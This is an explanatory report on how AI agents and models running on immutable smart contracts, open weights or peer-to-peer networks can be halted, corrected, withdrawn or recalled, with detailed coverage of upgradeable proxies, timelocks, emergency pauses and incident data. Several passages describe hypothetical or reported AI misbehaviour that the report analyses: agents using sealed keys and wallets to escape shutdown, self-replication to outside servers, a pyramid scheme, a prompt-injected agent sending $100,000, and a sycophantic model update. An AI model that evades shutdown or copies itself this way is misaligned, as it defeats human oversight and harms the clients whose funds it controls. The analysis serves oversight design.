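# Stopping and Recalling AI on Immutable Contracts, Open Weights and Peer-to-Peer Networks

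## What it takes to stop an AI system that nobody fully controls

Most AI systems run on computers that a single company owns or rents, so that company can change the system or switch it off at any time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for setting access to AI models according to how powerful they are, lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit requests, detect unusual activity, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

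Some infrastructure is designed without the usual means of shutting a system down. A program on a public blockchain can keep running after its author loses interest in it or regrets it. Anyone who has a published model's files can use them. A peer-to-peer network runs on its members' own computers, so it may have no central machine to shut down. People now run AI systems on all three, and the practical question is who, if anyone, can still stop such a system, and how much of it they can stop.

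The known accidents are fairly small so far. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions by itself) that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent to hand over $100,000 in ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, by slipping it a malicious command. A bank can often reverse a payment that went to the wrong person, but nobody has that job on a blockchain.

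### Three substrates and a sealed chip

An AI system's substrate is the infrastructure that stores or runs it. Blockchains, published weights and peer-to-peer networks each make a system hard to stop or recall for a different reason.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, compares a blockchain to a bulletin board where anyone can post a message, called a transaction, and nobody can remove one. The computers that maintain the board, called nodes, follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the messages, and each keeps a full copy of the record. These copies make reversal hard. No administrator can delete an entry, so to undo a payment someone would have to persuade most of the network to accept a different history, though Marino and Juels concede that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once. Public blockchains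 also aim at censorship resistance, which means that a user can always get a valid transaction onto the record in reasonable time. This protects a malfunctioning agent's trades as well as a dissident's donations.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that all the nodes execute under the same rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, uses Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, where a buyer puts in money, chooses a snack and gets it without a shopkeeper. The contract has its own address and balance, it runs as written, and by default nobody can delete it.

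The same page shows a sample contract that sells cupcakes for one ether each. The contract has an owner, but the code only lets the owner restock. It has no function to change the price, stop sales or withdraw the takings, so any ether customers paid would stay in the contract permanently. This is a teaching example, and a professional would have given the owner more powers. Those powers must be written into the code before deployment, because a contract has no other source of them. A contract is immutable if nobody can replace its code and it has no owner with special powers.

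Smart contracts are also too small to hold a large language model, which takes up many gigabytes. Ethereum limits a single contract to 24 kilobytes. Allen and colleagues explain that heavy computing has to happen elsewhere because every validating node repeats every computation. So "AI on the blockchain" nearly always means an AI that runs on an ordinary computer and has a key to something on the blockchain. Contracts also cannot look up outside facts such as share prices, so they depend on oracles, services that post such data to the chain.

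Published models are hard to stop because people can copy them freely. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes a range of access from models no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. The *Report* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. A developer can also publish a fixed version of a model but can't make anyone install it.

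A peer-to-peer network has no central host. In *Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture*, a document for the Internet Architecture Board, Camarillo (2009) applies the term to systems whose members pool their own machines to provide a service and both give and receive it. BitTorrent, for example, cuts a file into pieces, and each computer that downloads pieces also uploads the ones it already has. How hard such a network is to stop depends on its design. "Hybrid" systems need a central machine to function, while "pure" ones keep working after the loss of any single member. Camarillo's classification leaves out the servers that admit new members and help them find each other, so even a pure network can have an entry point that somebody controls.

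A trusted execution environment (TEE) can make reversal harder on any of these substrates. A TEE is a sealed part of a processor where software runs out of reach of the machine's operating system. The chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that shows outsiders which program is running. Most phones have a TEE to protect things like face data. An AI agent becomes harder to stop when its cryptographic key is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it, because nobody else, including the person who deployed the agent, can then sign in its place. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents that outlast their owners, Hu and Fangting (2026) call such agents sovereign and write that none of the parties involved can stop them.

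Allen and colleagues note that whoever operates a trusted execution environment (TEE) can interrupt it and, without extra protection, can even roll it back to an earlier state. The TEE protects secrets, but it doesn't stop the operator from shutting off the machine. Its protection of secrets is also imperfect, because chipmakers designed the current server versions to withstand hostile software and gave up some protection against people with physical access to the hardware.

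### Halting, correcting, withdrawing, recalling

"Shutting down" an AI model can mean several things. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI cases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published gpt-oss-120b as open weights. If that model had turned out as badly, OpenAI could have stopped offering it but done little else. People were downloading it from Hugging Face over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and they know of no reliable way to keep existing copies out of use.

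Four aims are tangled up here:

- Halting makes a running system stop acting, whether or not copies of it remain.
- Correcting changes what a system does while it stays in service. Correctability is the standing ability to change or stop a system after deployment.
- Withdrawing ends the supply from now on and leaves existing copies where they are.
- Recalling reaches the copies that other people already have, and gets them back or disables them.

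When OpenAI reverted GPT-4o, that single action halted the bad version, corrected the service and withdrew the update. OpenAI had no copies to recall because the weights had never left its control. For gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, each of those aims requires a separate action, and OpenAI cannot achieve the most important one, which is withdrawing the copies people have already downloaded.

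The EU's AI Act draws part of the same distinction. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, recall is any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of an AI system, or to take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept both definitions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Both depend on a measure's aim, so a recall of a much-copied model could meet the legal definition and still leave most of the copies working.

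### The layers of a $50 million trading agent

A hypothetical example shows where people can intervene. Suppose a small investment firm deploys an AI agent to trade cryptocurrency with $50 million of clients' money. The money is held in a wallet contract, a smart contract that carries out any trade signed with the agent's private key. It consists of $20 million in ether and $30 million in a stablecoin, a token that a company issues and keeps at a value of one dollar. One night the agent starts buying a nearly worthless token at higher and higher prices.

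| Layer | In the example | Who could stop it | What would remove that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that picks the trades | The company that serves the model, by closing the firm's account | Open weights that the firm downloaded and runs itself |
| Runtime | The program that passes prices to the model and sends off its orders, on a rented server | The firm, or the cloud company that owns the server | A peer-to-peer network where other hosts can restart the program |
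| Keys and money | The signing key, the stablecoins and the ether | Anyone else who can use or replace the key; the stablecoin's issuer, for its own token; an exchange or custodial wallet, if the funds pass through one | A key sealed in a TEE; ether in place of stablecoins, kept away from exchanges |
| Contracts | The wallet contract and the trading contracts it deals with | Anyone whom the contract's author gave the power to pause or change it | An immutable contract |
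| Data feeds | The oracle that posts prices | The oracle's operators | Several independent oracles |

A dependency is any outside service that the agent needs to keep working, and removing just one is enough to halt it. If the cloud company turns off a trading agent's server and the agent has nowhere else to run, it stops trading immediately, even if the contract is immutable. A recall, by contrast, fails if even one copy of the weights survives.

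However, a halt can lock up the money an agent controls. If the wallet contract accepts only the agent's key, and the only copy of that key is sealed in a TEE on the server that has just gone offline, nobody can move the $50 million in the contract. The halt also doesn't reverse the bad trades. The firm needed a way to correct the agent, perhaps with a new key and a better model, but it could only shut the agent down.

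The firm could have put a safeguard in the wallet contract from the start. For trades above a certain size, it might have required a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders sign, for instance four out of seven. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains that a language model can give different answers to the same input, while a blockchain executes any valid instruction exactly and irreversibly. Any checks therefore have to come after the model's output and before the trade is executed.

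An agent also depends on money to pay transaction fees and server rent, so cutting off its funds can stop it. But Hu and Fangting observe that anyone can restart a bankrupt agent on decentralised infrastructure by topping up its wallet, even decades later.

### Why a wallet does not make an agent unstoppable

Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. The cupcake contract has a great deal of execution autonomy but no intelligence. Today's AI agents have substantial intelligence autonomy but often no execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the servers they run on. A wallet adds neither kind, though companies that sell wallets for AI agents often claim that it makes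 an agent autonomous. It adds automation, because the agent can pay and trade without a person approving each step.

So the $50 million cannot by itself keep the trading agent running once the cloud company decides to shut it down. The agent could use the money to gain execution autonomy if it were able to rent a second host, copy itself there and keep up the payments. Partly for this reason, Marino and Juels argue that mere access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability. Allen and colleagues also take the possibility seriously. They cite one experiment in which models made a live copy of themselves on the machine they were already using, and another in which models managed many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers but not the whole sequence, with identity checks a particular obstacle. Such results go out of date quickly, but agents still lack the skill to do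 all the copying and renting themselves, and the wallet only covers the bills. The balance between skill and money may be different for agents with sealed keys.

Stopping an agent may also leave what it has made running. Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. It launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which can keep collecting money from new victims after the agent is switched off.

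With immutable contracts, open weights and peer-to-peer networks, people's ability to stop a system depends on whether anyone has the key, the switch or the only copy. This problem arises even for a program with no goals, such as the cupcake machine, whose price nobody can lower. Much of the public discussion of kill switches is instead about whether a system would resist. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reported that strong AI systems run across many machines with no single plug to pull, and that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

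### Why people choose infrastructure they cannot reverse

The power to stop something can be abused. Banks can freeze accounts, for example, and governments can pressure banks to do so. Allen and colleagues point out that on a properly decentralised blockchain, nobody can confiscate a user's assets by blocking transactions, and an AI agent's payments are treated the same as a person's.

Open weights appeal to people partly because they allow independence from the model's developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who run models on their own devices to keep sensitive data away from other companies, and developers who adapt models to minority languages. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Such projects are less risky to start when the original developer cannot withdraw the model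 partway through.

An operator may also give up control so that it cannot later change its mind. Allen and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a platform that decides how many advertisements its users see. As long as the platform controls the number, it will choose whatever earns the most, and users have little reason to believe a promise to limit them. If it verifiably hands the decision to the users, the promise becomes a credible commitment, which others can rely on because the platform has given up the power to break it.

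The clients of the invented trading firm might also want a wallet contract without an owner, so that the firm cannot raise its fees or disappear with the $50 million. But then the firm could not fix a bug either. The clients would do well to read the code before they pay in, because many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", a phrase that Allen and colleagues repeat, and somebody may still have a key.

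## Immutable contracts and upgradeable proxies

The key to look for in a smart contract is usually the one that can replace its code. Nobody can edit a contract's code after deployment on Ethereum, but a developer can build the contract as an upgradeable proxy, which keeps a fixed address and forwards every call to replaceable code at another address. The key, group or vote that can swap this code is the upgrade authority. If an AI agent's wallet contract has an upgrade authority, that authority can correct the contract. Otherwise, the original rules apply for as long as the blockchain runs.

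### What immutability freezes

A contract consists of code and storage. The storage holds values that can change, such as balances, settings and the owner's address. Immutability fixes the code, and therefore the rules for changing the storage. An immutable contract can still have an adjustable fee if its code includes a function for changing it.

*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026), a design for enforcing restrictions on assets without a custodian, gives a template for strictly immutable contracts, which give nobody such powers. These contracts must have no administrator, proxy, upgrade mechanism or self-destruct instruction.

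A large model has to run outside the blockchain, so the contract for an AI system usually holds money, permissions (which key may trade, and how much), and a cryptographic commitment to the model. The commitment is typically a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone with a copy of the file can check whether it is the approved one.

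If the code has no function for replacing the hash, the choice of model is permanent. The trading firm might learn that its approved model is vulnerable to a common scam and still be unable to approve a better one. Yet the contract doesn't preserve the model, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. If every copy of the weights were lost, the contract would still accept only that model, and nobody could run it.

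A hash also doesn't show which model produced a given order. The contract receives only a message and a signature, so the firm could sign a different model's orders with the same key. Ruling this out requires what Allen and colleagues call computational integrity, a certificate that a particular program produced this output from this input. A TEE's attestation or a cryptographic proof can serve as the certificate. Checking the proof usually takes much less computation than rerunning the program.

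Small models can run inside contracts. A scoring formula with a few dozen weights would fit into an Ethereum contract, and if that contract were immutable, its author could neither retrain the formula nor switch it off. The Internet Computer, a blockchain built for heavier programs, has run image-recognition models inside its contracts. Each contract there has a list of controllers, which are accounts that can stop it, replace its code or delete it. An author can empty the list, but the token holders who vote on the network's software would still have power over the machines that run the contract.

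### Self-destruct and the Parity library

Until March 2024, authors could build a real off switch into an Ethereum contract. When the contract executed the self-destruct instruction, Ethereum deleted its code and storage at the end of the transaction and sent its ether to an address the caller or author had chosen.

The instruction also made some contracts less permanent than they looked. In 2019 Ethereum added another instruction, CREATE2, that lets a developer fix a contract's address in advance. A developer could then destroy a contract and put different code at the same address. This is known as a metamorphic upgrade, and only 41 contracts had used it by July 2021.

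Self-destruct caused one of Ethereum's costliest accidents. Parity, a company that made wallet software, had put most of its wallet code into one shared library contract. Each customer's wallet held the customer's money and used the library's code to move it. But nobody had initialised the library by running the set-up function that records an owner. In November 2017 a stranger called that function, became the library's owner and made it self-destruct, which disabled all the wallets at once. They still had their balances but no longer had any code for spending them. Each wallet had the library's address fixed in its code, so its owner couldn't point it to a replacement. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the locked funds at about $155 million.

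In March 2024 Ethereum adopted Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) 6780, which removed most of the self-destruct instruction's effect. Self-destruct still sends the ether away, but it leaves the code and storage in place unless it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. A stranger can therefore no longer delete an established library on Ethereum, though the change didn't restore Parity's. A developer can also no longer swap an established contract's code by destroying it first. If the author of an agent's wallet relied on self-destruct as an off switch, triggering it now would empty the wallet of ether but leave the contract running, and it could still accept new deposits and trade any other tokens it holds.

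### How a proxy works

Parity's wallets used an instruction called delegatecall to borrow the library's code. Most upgradeable contracts now depend on the same instruction. Meisami and Bodell (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns*, print a minimal proxy of about nine lines. It stores two addresses, one for the administrator and one for the logic contract, which contains the working code. A call goes through it as follows:

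1. A user or an agent sends a call, such as an order to trade ten ether, to the proxy's address.
2. The proxy has no trading function, so its fallback function, which handles every call it doesn't recognise, takes over.
3. The fallback function looks up the logic contract's address and uses delegatecall to run the code there as if it were the proxy's own. The code reads and writes the proxy's storage, spends the proxy's money and treats the original caller as the sender.
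4. The proxy passes the result back to the caller.

An upgrade changes one stored value, the address of the logic contract that the proxy uses. The administrator calls the proxy's upgrade function with a new address, and the function checks who is calling and overwrites the old one. From the next call on, the proxy runs the new code on the existing storage. The old logic contract remains on the blockchain, unchanged but unused. Ethereum's documentation, in *Upgrading smart contracts*, therefore distinguishes upgradeability from mutability. However, the same address now behaves differently, so a client who checked the old code can't rely on that check for the new code.

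Developers who don't want a proxy can deploy a new version at a new address and ask everyone to move. This withdraws support for the old contract but doesn't stop it from running. The developers of Uniswap, a token exchange, released new versions this way, and versions 1 and 2 kept working at their old addresses after version 3 appeared.

### Who can upgrade, and how to give up the power

Ethereum identifies a function by a four-byte code, so two functions with different names can share an identifier. If a function in the logic contract had the same identifier as the proxy's upgrade function, an administrator trying to call the first could accidentally replace the contract's logic. Proxy designs differ partly in how they avoid this clash, and therefore in where they keep the power to upgrade.

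| Design | Where the upgrade power sits | How to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | In the proxy. The administrator's calls reach only the upgrade functions, and everyone else's go to the logic contract | Transfer the administrator's role to an address that nobody controls |
| UUPS (universal upgradeable proxy standard) | In the logic contract, which contains the upgrade function | Install a final version without that function, or give up the role that may call it |
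| Beacon | In a separate contract, the beacon, where many proxies look up the address of their code | Give up ownership of the beacon, along with any power to point the proxies to another one |
| Diamond | In a table that assigns each function to one of several logic contracts | Remove the function that edits the table |

With a beacon proxy, an operator could correct a thousand agents' wallets in one transaction, but a thief with the beacon's key could rob them just as quickly. A diamond proxy lets the operator replace the trading function without changing the withdrawal function. With UUPS, a developer who forgets to include the upgrade function in a new version makes the contract immutable.

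Clients checking whether a firm has really given up its power need to examine more than the upgrade function. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) scores the security of bridges, services that move tokens from one blockchain to another. It gives immutable code full marks only if nobody can change the settings that decide whose messages the bridge accepts. Similarly, a firm that gives up the right to replace a trading wallet's code could still replace the oracle that supplies prices.

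Public tools can also show clients the wrong code. Websites such as Etherscan identify a proxy's logic contract by looking for its address in a standard place in storage. Wang and colleagues describe a contract with a decoy address there and the real one elsewhere, so Etherscan displayed code that the contract never ran. They found 319 Ethereum contracts for which such websites displayed a false logic contract.

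The network a contract runs on may also have an upgrade authority. Many contracts run on layer-2 networks, cheaper blockchains that post their results to Ethereum through a bridge contract. Anyone who can upgrade that bridge contract can change which results Ethereum accepts, and so override every contract on the network, including the immutable ones.

### Upgrading the trading agent's wallet

Suppose the trading firm put its wallet contract behind a transparent proxy before it took any money. Version 1 of the logic contract carries out any trade signed with the agent's key. After the agent starts buying the nearly worthless token, the firm wants a version 2 that limits trading to $1 million a day, allows only tokens on a list and approves the hash of a newer model.

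The proxy accepts upgrades only from a timelock, a contract that enforces a waiting period between the announcement of a change and its execution. The timelock in turn takes proposals only from a multisig that needs four of seven keyholders. The upgrade would go like this:

1. On Monday morning the firm deploys version 2 at a new address. The wallet still runs version 1.
2. At noon, four keyholders sign a proposal. The timelock records the exact change (the new address, daily limit, token list and model hash) and the earliest time for it, which is noon on Wednesday.
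3. For 48 hours anyone can read the new code, and clients who dislike it can leave if the contract lets them withdraw. The keyholders can cancel the proposal, but they can't alter it or speed it up.
4. On Wednesday afternoon someone triggers the change. In one transaction, the proxy stores the new address and version 2's set-up function writes the new settings.
5. The agent sends an order for $3 million to the same address as before, and version 2 rejects it. Whatever is left of the $50 million hasn't moved.

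But from Monday to Wednesday the agent kept trading under version 1. If it was losing $500,000 an hour, the waiting period cost the clients $24 million. The delay protects clients against a dishonest firm, but it also prevents an honest firm from quickly fixing a faulty agent. Many contracts therefore also let somebody pause them immediately without changing the code.

Unless the wallet requires a certificate with each order, the new model hash would not stop the old model from trading within the new limits, because the old model still has a valid key. The firm should therefore replace the key in the same upgrade. It can do so even if the old key is sealed in a TEE, because the proxy's storage determines which key the wallet accepts. If the wallet were immutable and had no function for changing keys, the firm could not replace the old key.

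Designers disagree about how long to wait. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their top score to delays of at least 48 hours, and acknowledge that the cut-off is a judgement. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* includes an intermediate template with a delay of at least seven days and a multisig of at least five out of nine. Under that template, users' existing commitments keep the settings that applied when they were made. A similar rule would protect the trading firm's existing clients from a fee increase, but it would also keep their money under the old policy, which has no spending limit.

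Putting the decision to a vote takes even longer. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) describes three settings for each proposal: a minimum time before the count, a maximum time for the vote and a timelock before the new version goes live. A community needs all three if it wants everyone to have a say, but none of them suits an emergency at night.

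An advertised delay may also have exceptions. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that some timelocks include a role that can act immediately, so their software treats any contract with such a role as having no delay.

### How many contracts can change, and how many do

Only a small share of contracts are upgradeable. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts deployed on Ethereum up to September 2022. It found that 14.2% were proxies and classed 32.2% of proxies as upgradeable. The others pass calls to a fixed address, often because a thin proxy costs less to deploy than another full copy of the code. If the same split held for every proxy, about 4.6% of all contracts would have been upgradeable. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) found that 3% of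 44 million contracts were upgradeable.

These studies looked for different things. Ebrahimi and colleagues identified proxies by their behaviour, counting any contract that had received a call and passed it on with delegatecall, so their method can't find a proxy that nobody has used. When they inspected 385 randomly chosen contracts by hand, 23.4% were proxies, and most of the ones their method had missed had never received a call.

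Qasse and colleagues instead searched for code patterns from seven published standards, which works for unused contracts but can miss the many home-made designs. Wang and colleagues looked at 83,085 contracts whose code had changed, on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain, and found that only 30% followed the two standards they checked for. Searching for patterns can also produce false alarms. Slither, a popular program for analysing contracts, used to flag any contract with "Proxy" in its name. Meisami and Bodell improved its method and found that about 70% of the contracts it had flagged as upgradeable proxies were not.

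The percentage of contracts that are upgradeable is a poor guide to how many projects chose to keep an upgrade power, because many contracts are mass-produced. According to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025), 11 deployers account for half of all live contracts. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, gave each of its users a separate proxy. About 1.4 million proxies were in use on Ethereum between September 2020 and July 2021, but they belonged to only about 13,000 distinct systems.

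Few upgradeable contracts change. For *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 57,118 open-source proxies from eight blockchains and reported that 583 had changed their code. All 583 were on Ethereum, where the researchers could recover the code history of only 32,186 of the 44,282 proxies. The upgrade rate among those 32,186 was 1.8% up to March 2024, compared with 1% if all 57,118 proxies are counted.

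Qasse and colleagues report an even lower rate, 0.34% of upgradeable contracts. Wang and colleagues report about 10% of 830,387 contracts. Their figure is higher mainly because they considered only contracts that had used delegatecall on more than one address. This excluded proxies that had only ever used one logic contract, which Ebrahimi and colleagues found to be 99.56% of all proxies.

These low rates don't show that developers could do without the power to upgrade, because most contracts are hardly used and so don't get repaired. Qasse and colleagues found that about 90% of contracts had recorded only one transaction, usually their own creation. Large sums, however, depend on contracts that show signs of an administrator. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 contracts with the most ether and found that those with such signs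 held about 2.5 million ether in total. About $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokenised assets also depended on contracts of this kind.

The test counted a contract as having an administrator if it had ever recorded a transfer of ownership. This was too broad, because some owners can change only a fee, and a widely used template records a "transfer" even when the owner permanently gives up the role. The figures are therefore an upper estimate of how much money in these contracts someone holding an upgrade key could reach.

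### Who holds the upgrade keys

Of 7,470 upgradeable proxies in use on Ethereum between September 2020 and July 2021, 3,558 (48%) had a single private key as their upgrade authority, so whoever held that key could rewrite the contract alone. Another 988 (13%) had a recognisable multisig. The remaining 2,924 had a voting contract or another arrangement that couldn't be classified, including a few unusual multisigs. The count merged copies of the same system, so OpenSea's many user proxies didn't dominate the result.

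The count is now five years old, and newer studies mostly measure how much money the keys control or how much thieves have taken. Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 attacks on bridges between June 2021 and July 2026. In ten of them, someone stole or misused a key that could upgrade the bridge, move its funds or replace its signers, and the losses came to about $176 million. In four of the seven attacks for which they knew the timing, the money left within an hour of the change that made the theft possible. At DIMO, where one account could upgrade the contract without delay, the money left in 24 seconds.

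A blockchain records which address has the upgrade power but not who can use it. One person may hold all seven keys to a multisig, and a company may have split what looks like a single key among several employees. When Ahmadvand and colleagues sent their results to the teams behind 37 tokens, the most common objection was that the key was split in this way. The researchers kept the finding but marked it as cautionary, because outsiders cannot check such an arrangement on the blockchain.

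Voting spreads the power more widely only if many people hold votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a study of projects whose token holders vote on changes, found that power can become more concentrated when holders must register or lock up their tokens before voting, or when they can delegate their votes to someone else. Attackers can also use votes to make malicious upgrades. Wang and colleagues attribute two such upgrades to votes, one at Atlantis Loans that cost about $1 million and one at Curio that cost about $16 million.

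### When upgrades go wrong

Wang and colleagues collected 37 incidents related to upgrades, with losses of more than $400 million. The two Parity incidents of 2017 account for nearly half of that.

Storage collisions are a hazard specific to proxies. A contract keeps its values in numbered slots, and each new version of the code must use the same slot for the same value. Suppose version 1 of the trading wallet stores the number of past trades in slot 2, and version 2 expects the daily limit there. After 900,000 trades, the wallet would allow the agent to spend $900,000 a day, and the limit would rise with every trade. Developers can avoid this by leaving the old values in place and adding new ones after them. An upgrade to EFVault, an investment contract, reused a slot that held a very large deposit limit. The new code used that number in a price calculation, which led to a loss of about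 $5.1 million.

Pike Finance, a lending project, caused a storage collision while fixing a bug, according to Liu and colleagues. In April 2024, a thief exploited the bug to take about $300,000. The team upgraded the contract to fix it, but the upgrade added code that shifted the contract's storage. The contract could no longer find the value that recorded its initialisation, so it behaved as if nobody had set it up. Another attacker used this to install a malicious version and took $1.6 million.

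*Bridging Immutability with Flexibility* (Hossain, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building upgrades into Ethereum itself. In the prototype, people with a stake in a contract vote on new code, and the network then moves the stored values to the storage locations that the new code uses. They can also vote to suspend the contract while they deliberate. This would remove the need for proxies, but the whole network would have to adopt a modified version of the software that Ethereum's nodes run.

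Initialisation is another weak point. An ordinary contract sets itself up once, at deployment, but a logic contract can't set up a proxy this way because it would write to its own storage. The proxy therefore needs a separate set-up function, and whoever calls it first may become the owner. In July 2017, four months before the library accident, thieves called the set-up function of Parity's wallets a second time, made themselves the owners and took about $34 million. EIP-6780 doesn't prevent such thefts, because the thief doesn't need to destroy the wallet. The risk also returns with each new version. In August 2024, an upgrade to the Ronin bridge introduced a value that nobody set, so it stayed at zero and disabled a security check. Attackers took about $12 million.

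A successful upgrade can still break other contracts that depend on the upgraded one, including immutable ones. In May 2023 an upgrade at Aave, a large lending service, changed a function that other contracts relied on. Some of those contracts couldn't be updated to match because their code was fixed, and about $110 million was stuck for a week.

Some upgrades contain mistakes. SafeMoon, a token project, added a function for creating tokens and meant to restrict it to approved accounts. A stray exclamation mark reversed the check, so everyone except those accounts could create tokens. The incident cost about $8 million.

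Malicious upgrades were the most common type in the collection, with 14 incidents and about $115 million in losses. Most began with a stolen key. A multisig is safer than a single key, but at Radiant, another lending service, thieves obtained several keys and took about $58 million. At Wilder World, a thief who had compromised one governing contract installed malicious code in eight others.

Wang and colleagues were looking for harm from upgrades, so their list can't show how often an upgrade prevented a loss. Liu and colleagues offer a little evidence that upgrades could prevent losses. They examined 42 contracts hit by 27 attacks, with total losses of over $2 billion, and found that 15 were upgradeable proxies. The developers of those 15 could have closed the hole with a simple upgrade but didn't do so in time. A warning might not have helped the owners of the other contracts.

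If the only holder of an upgrade key loses it, the contract becomes immutable, whether or not it was ready. A careless upgrade can also stop a contract from functioning by pointing it to an address without working code. Wang and colleagues found 47 upgrades that pointed to the empty "zero address" and 97 that pointed to some other address without working code. The administrator of a transparent proxy can correct the address and start the contract again. With UUPS, nobody can undo the mistake, because the upgrade function was part of the code that the proxy has lost.

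## Emergency pauses and circuit breakers

To upgrade a faulty contract, a team has to find the fault, write new code and often wait out a timelock. A pause is faster because the contract's author wrote it in before deployment, so somebody only has to switch it on. It halts all or part of the contract, and the team can fix the fault later.

### How a pause works in code

If the trading firm had built a pause into its wallet contract, the code would have had four parts:

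- A stored flag, which is either on or off.
- A check at the head of the trading function. The function reads the flag before doing anything else and rejects the order if the flag is on.
- A role that may switch the flag on. A pause guardian has this power and no other, so it can stop the agent but can't replace the wallet's code or take the money.
- A rule for lifting the pause. Perhaps the guardian can lift it, or only a vote can, or it ends by itself after a set time.

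The check protects only the functions that contain it. The firm would leave it out of the withdrawal function so that clients could still take their money out. Developers also leave it out by accident. *Paused state is not checked*, a finding by the auditing company Zellic, describes a Beefy investment contract with functions that users could still call during a pause. Another Zellic finding, *Router pause state does not affect pair contracts*, describes a token exchange whose owner could pause the router, the contract that users normally go through, but anyone could keep trading by calling the contracts behind it directly.

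Deadlines also keep running during a pause. CodeHawks (2026), an auditing platform, describes a contract that accepted deposits until a fixed deadline. A pause blocked deposits without extending the deadline, so a long pause could use up the whole deposit period.

### Scope and authority

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies emergency powers by how much they stop and who may use them. It distinguishes five scopes, from broadest to narrowest.

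| Scope | What stops | In the trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Every application on a blockchain | The whole chain the wallet is on |
| Asset | One token, whoever holds it | The stablecoin, at this firm and everywhere else |
| Protocol | One application | All the wallets the firm runs |
| Module | One function of an application | Trading, while withdrawals continue |
| Account | Particular addresses | This one agent's key |

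The firm can build only the last three into its own contracts, because a network halt needs the chain's validators and an asset freeze usually needs the token's issuer.

Emergency measures can be controlled by a signer set, a delegated body or a governance process. A signer set is a fixed group of keyholders, sometimes just one person. Liqwid, a lending service, lets its core team halt part of its market with a single signature when an oracle fails. A delegated body is a council with a limited mandate that usually has to account for its actions afterwards. For example, the Emergency DAO at Curve, a token exchange, may stop new reward tokens from being issued but may not freeze deposits or withdrawals. In a governance process, token holders or the wider community decide, as when MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin, voted on emergency settings in March 2023 after another stablecoin it relied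 on lost its one-dollar price.

A narrow pause affects fewer bystanders, and Elem and Talmon found no sign that it works less well. Actions against single accounts or functions took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for actions against whole applications or networks. Their median containment success was 25.8%, compared with 10.0% for the broader actions. Both success rates are low, and in at least half of the broad interventions, it was too late to prevent most of the damage by the time anyone acted.

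Narrow measures are easier to get around, though. In November 2025, the Sonic blockchain froze an attacker's addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker could still sign approvals that let another address collect the tokens, and got away with 78.5% of the funds.

### How quickly people pause

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks and accidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022. Of the 183 victims, 87 had an emergency pause. Only one used it within the first hour, another 24 within six hours, and 26 more within two days. The remaining 36 didn't use it within two days.

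The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the incidents and found that faster pausing and public disclosure were associated with smaller losses. They found no strong evidence that merely having a pause function, or having been audited earlier, affected losses. The sample was small, but the result for pause functions makes sense, since owners often left them unused.

The newer data look much better. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency power could have applied in 601 of them. People used such a power in 130 incidents. The researchers could verify who acted, how fast and with what result for 52 of those interventions.

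| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to containment | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

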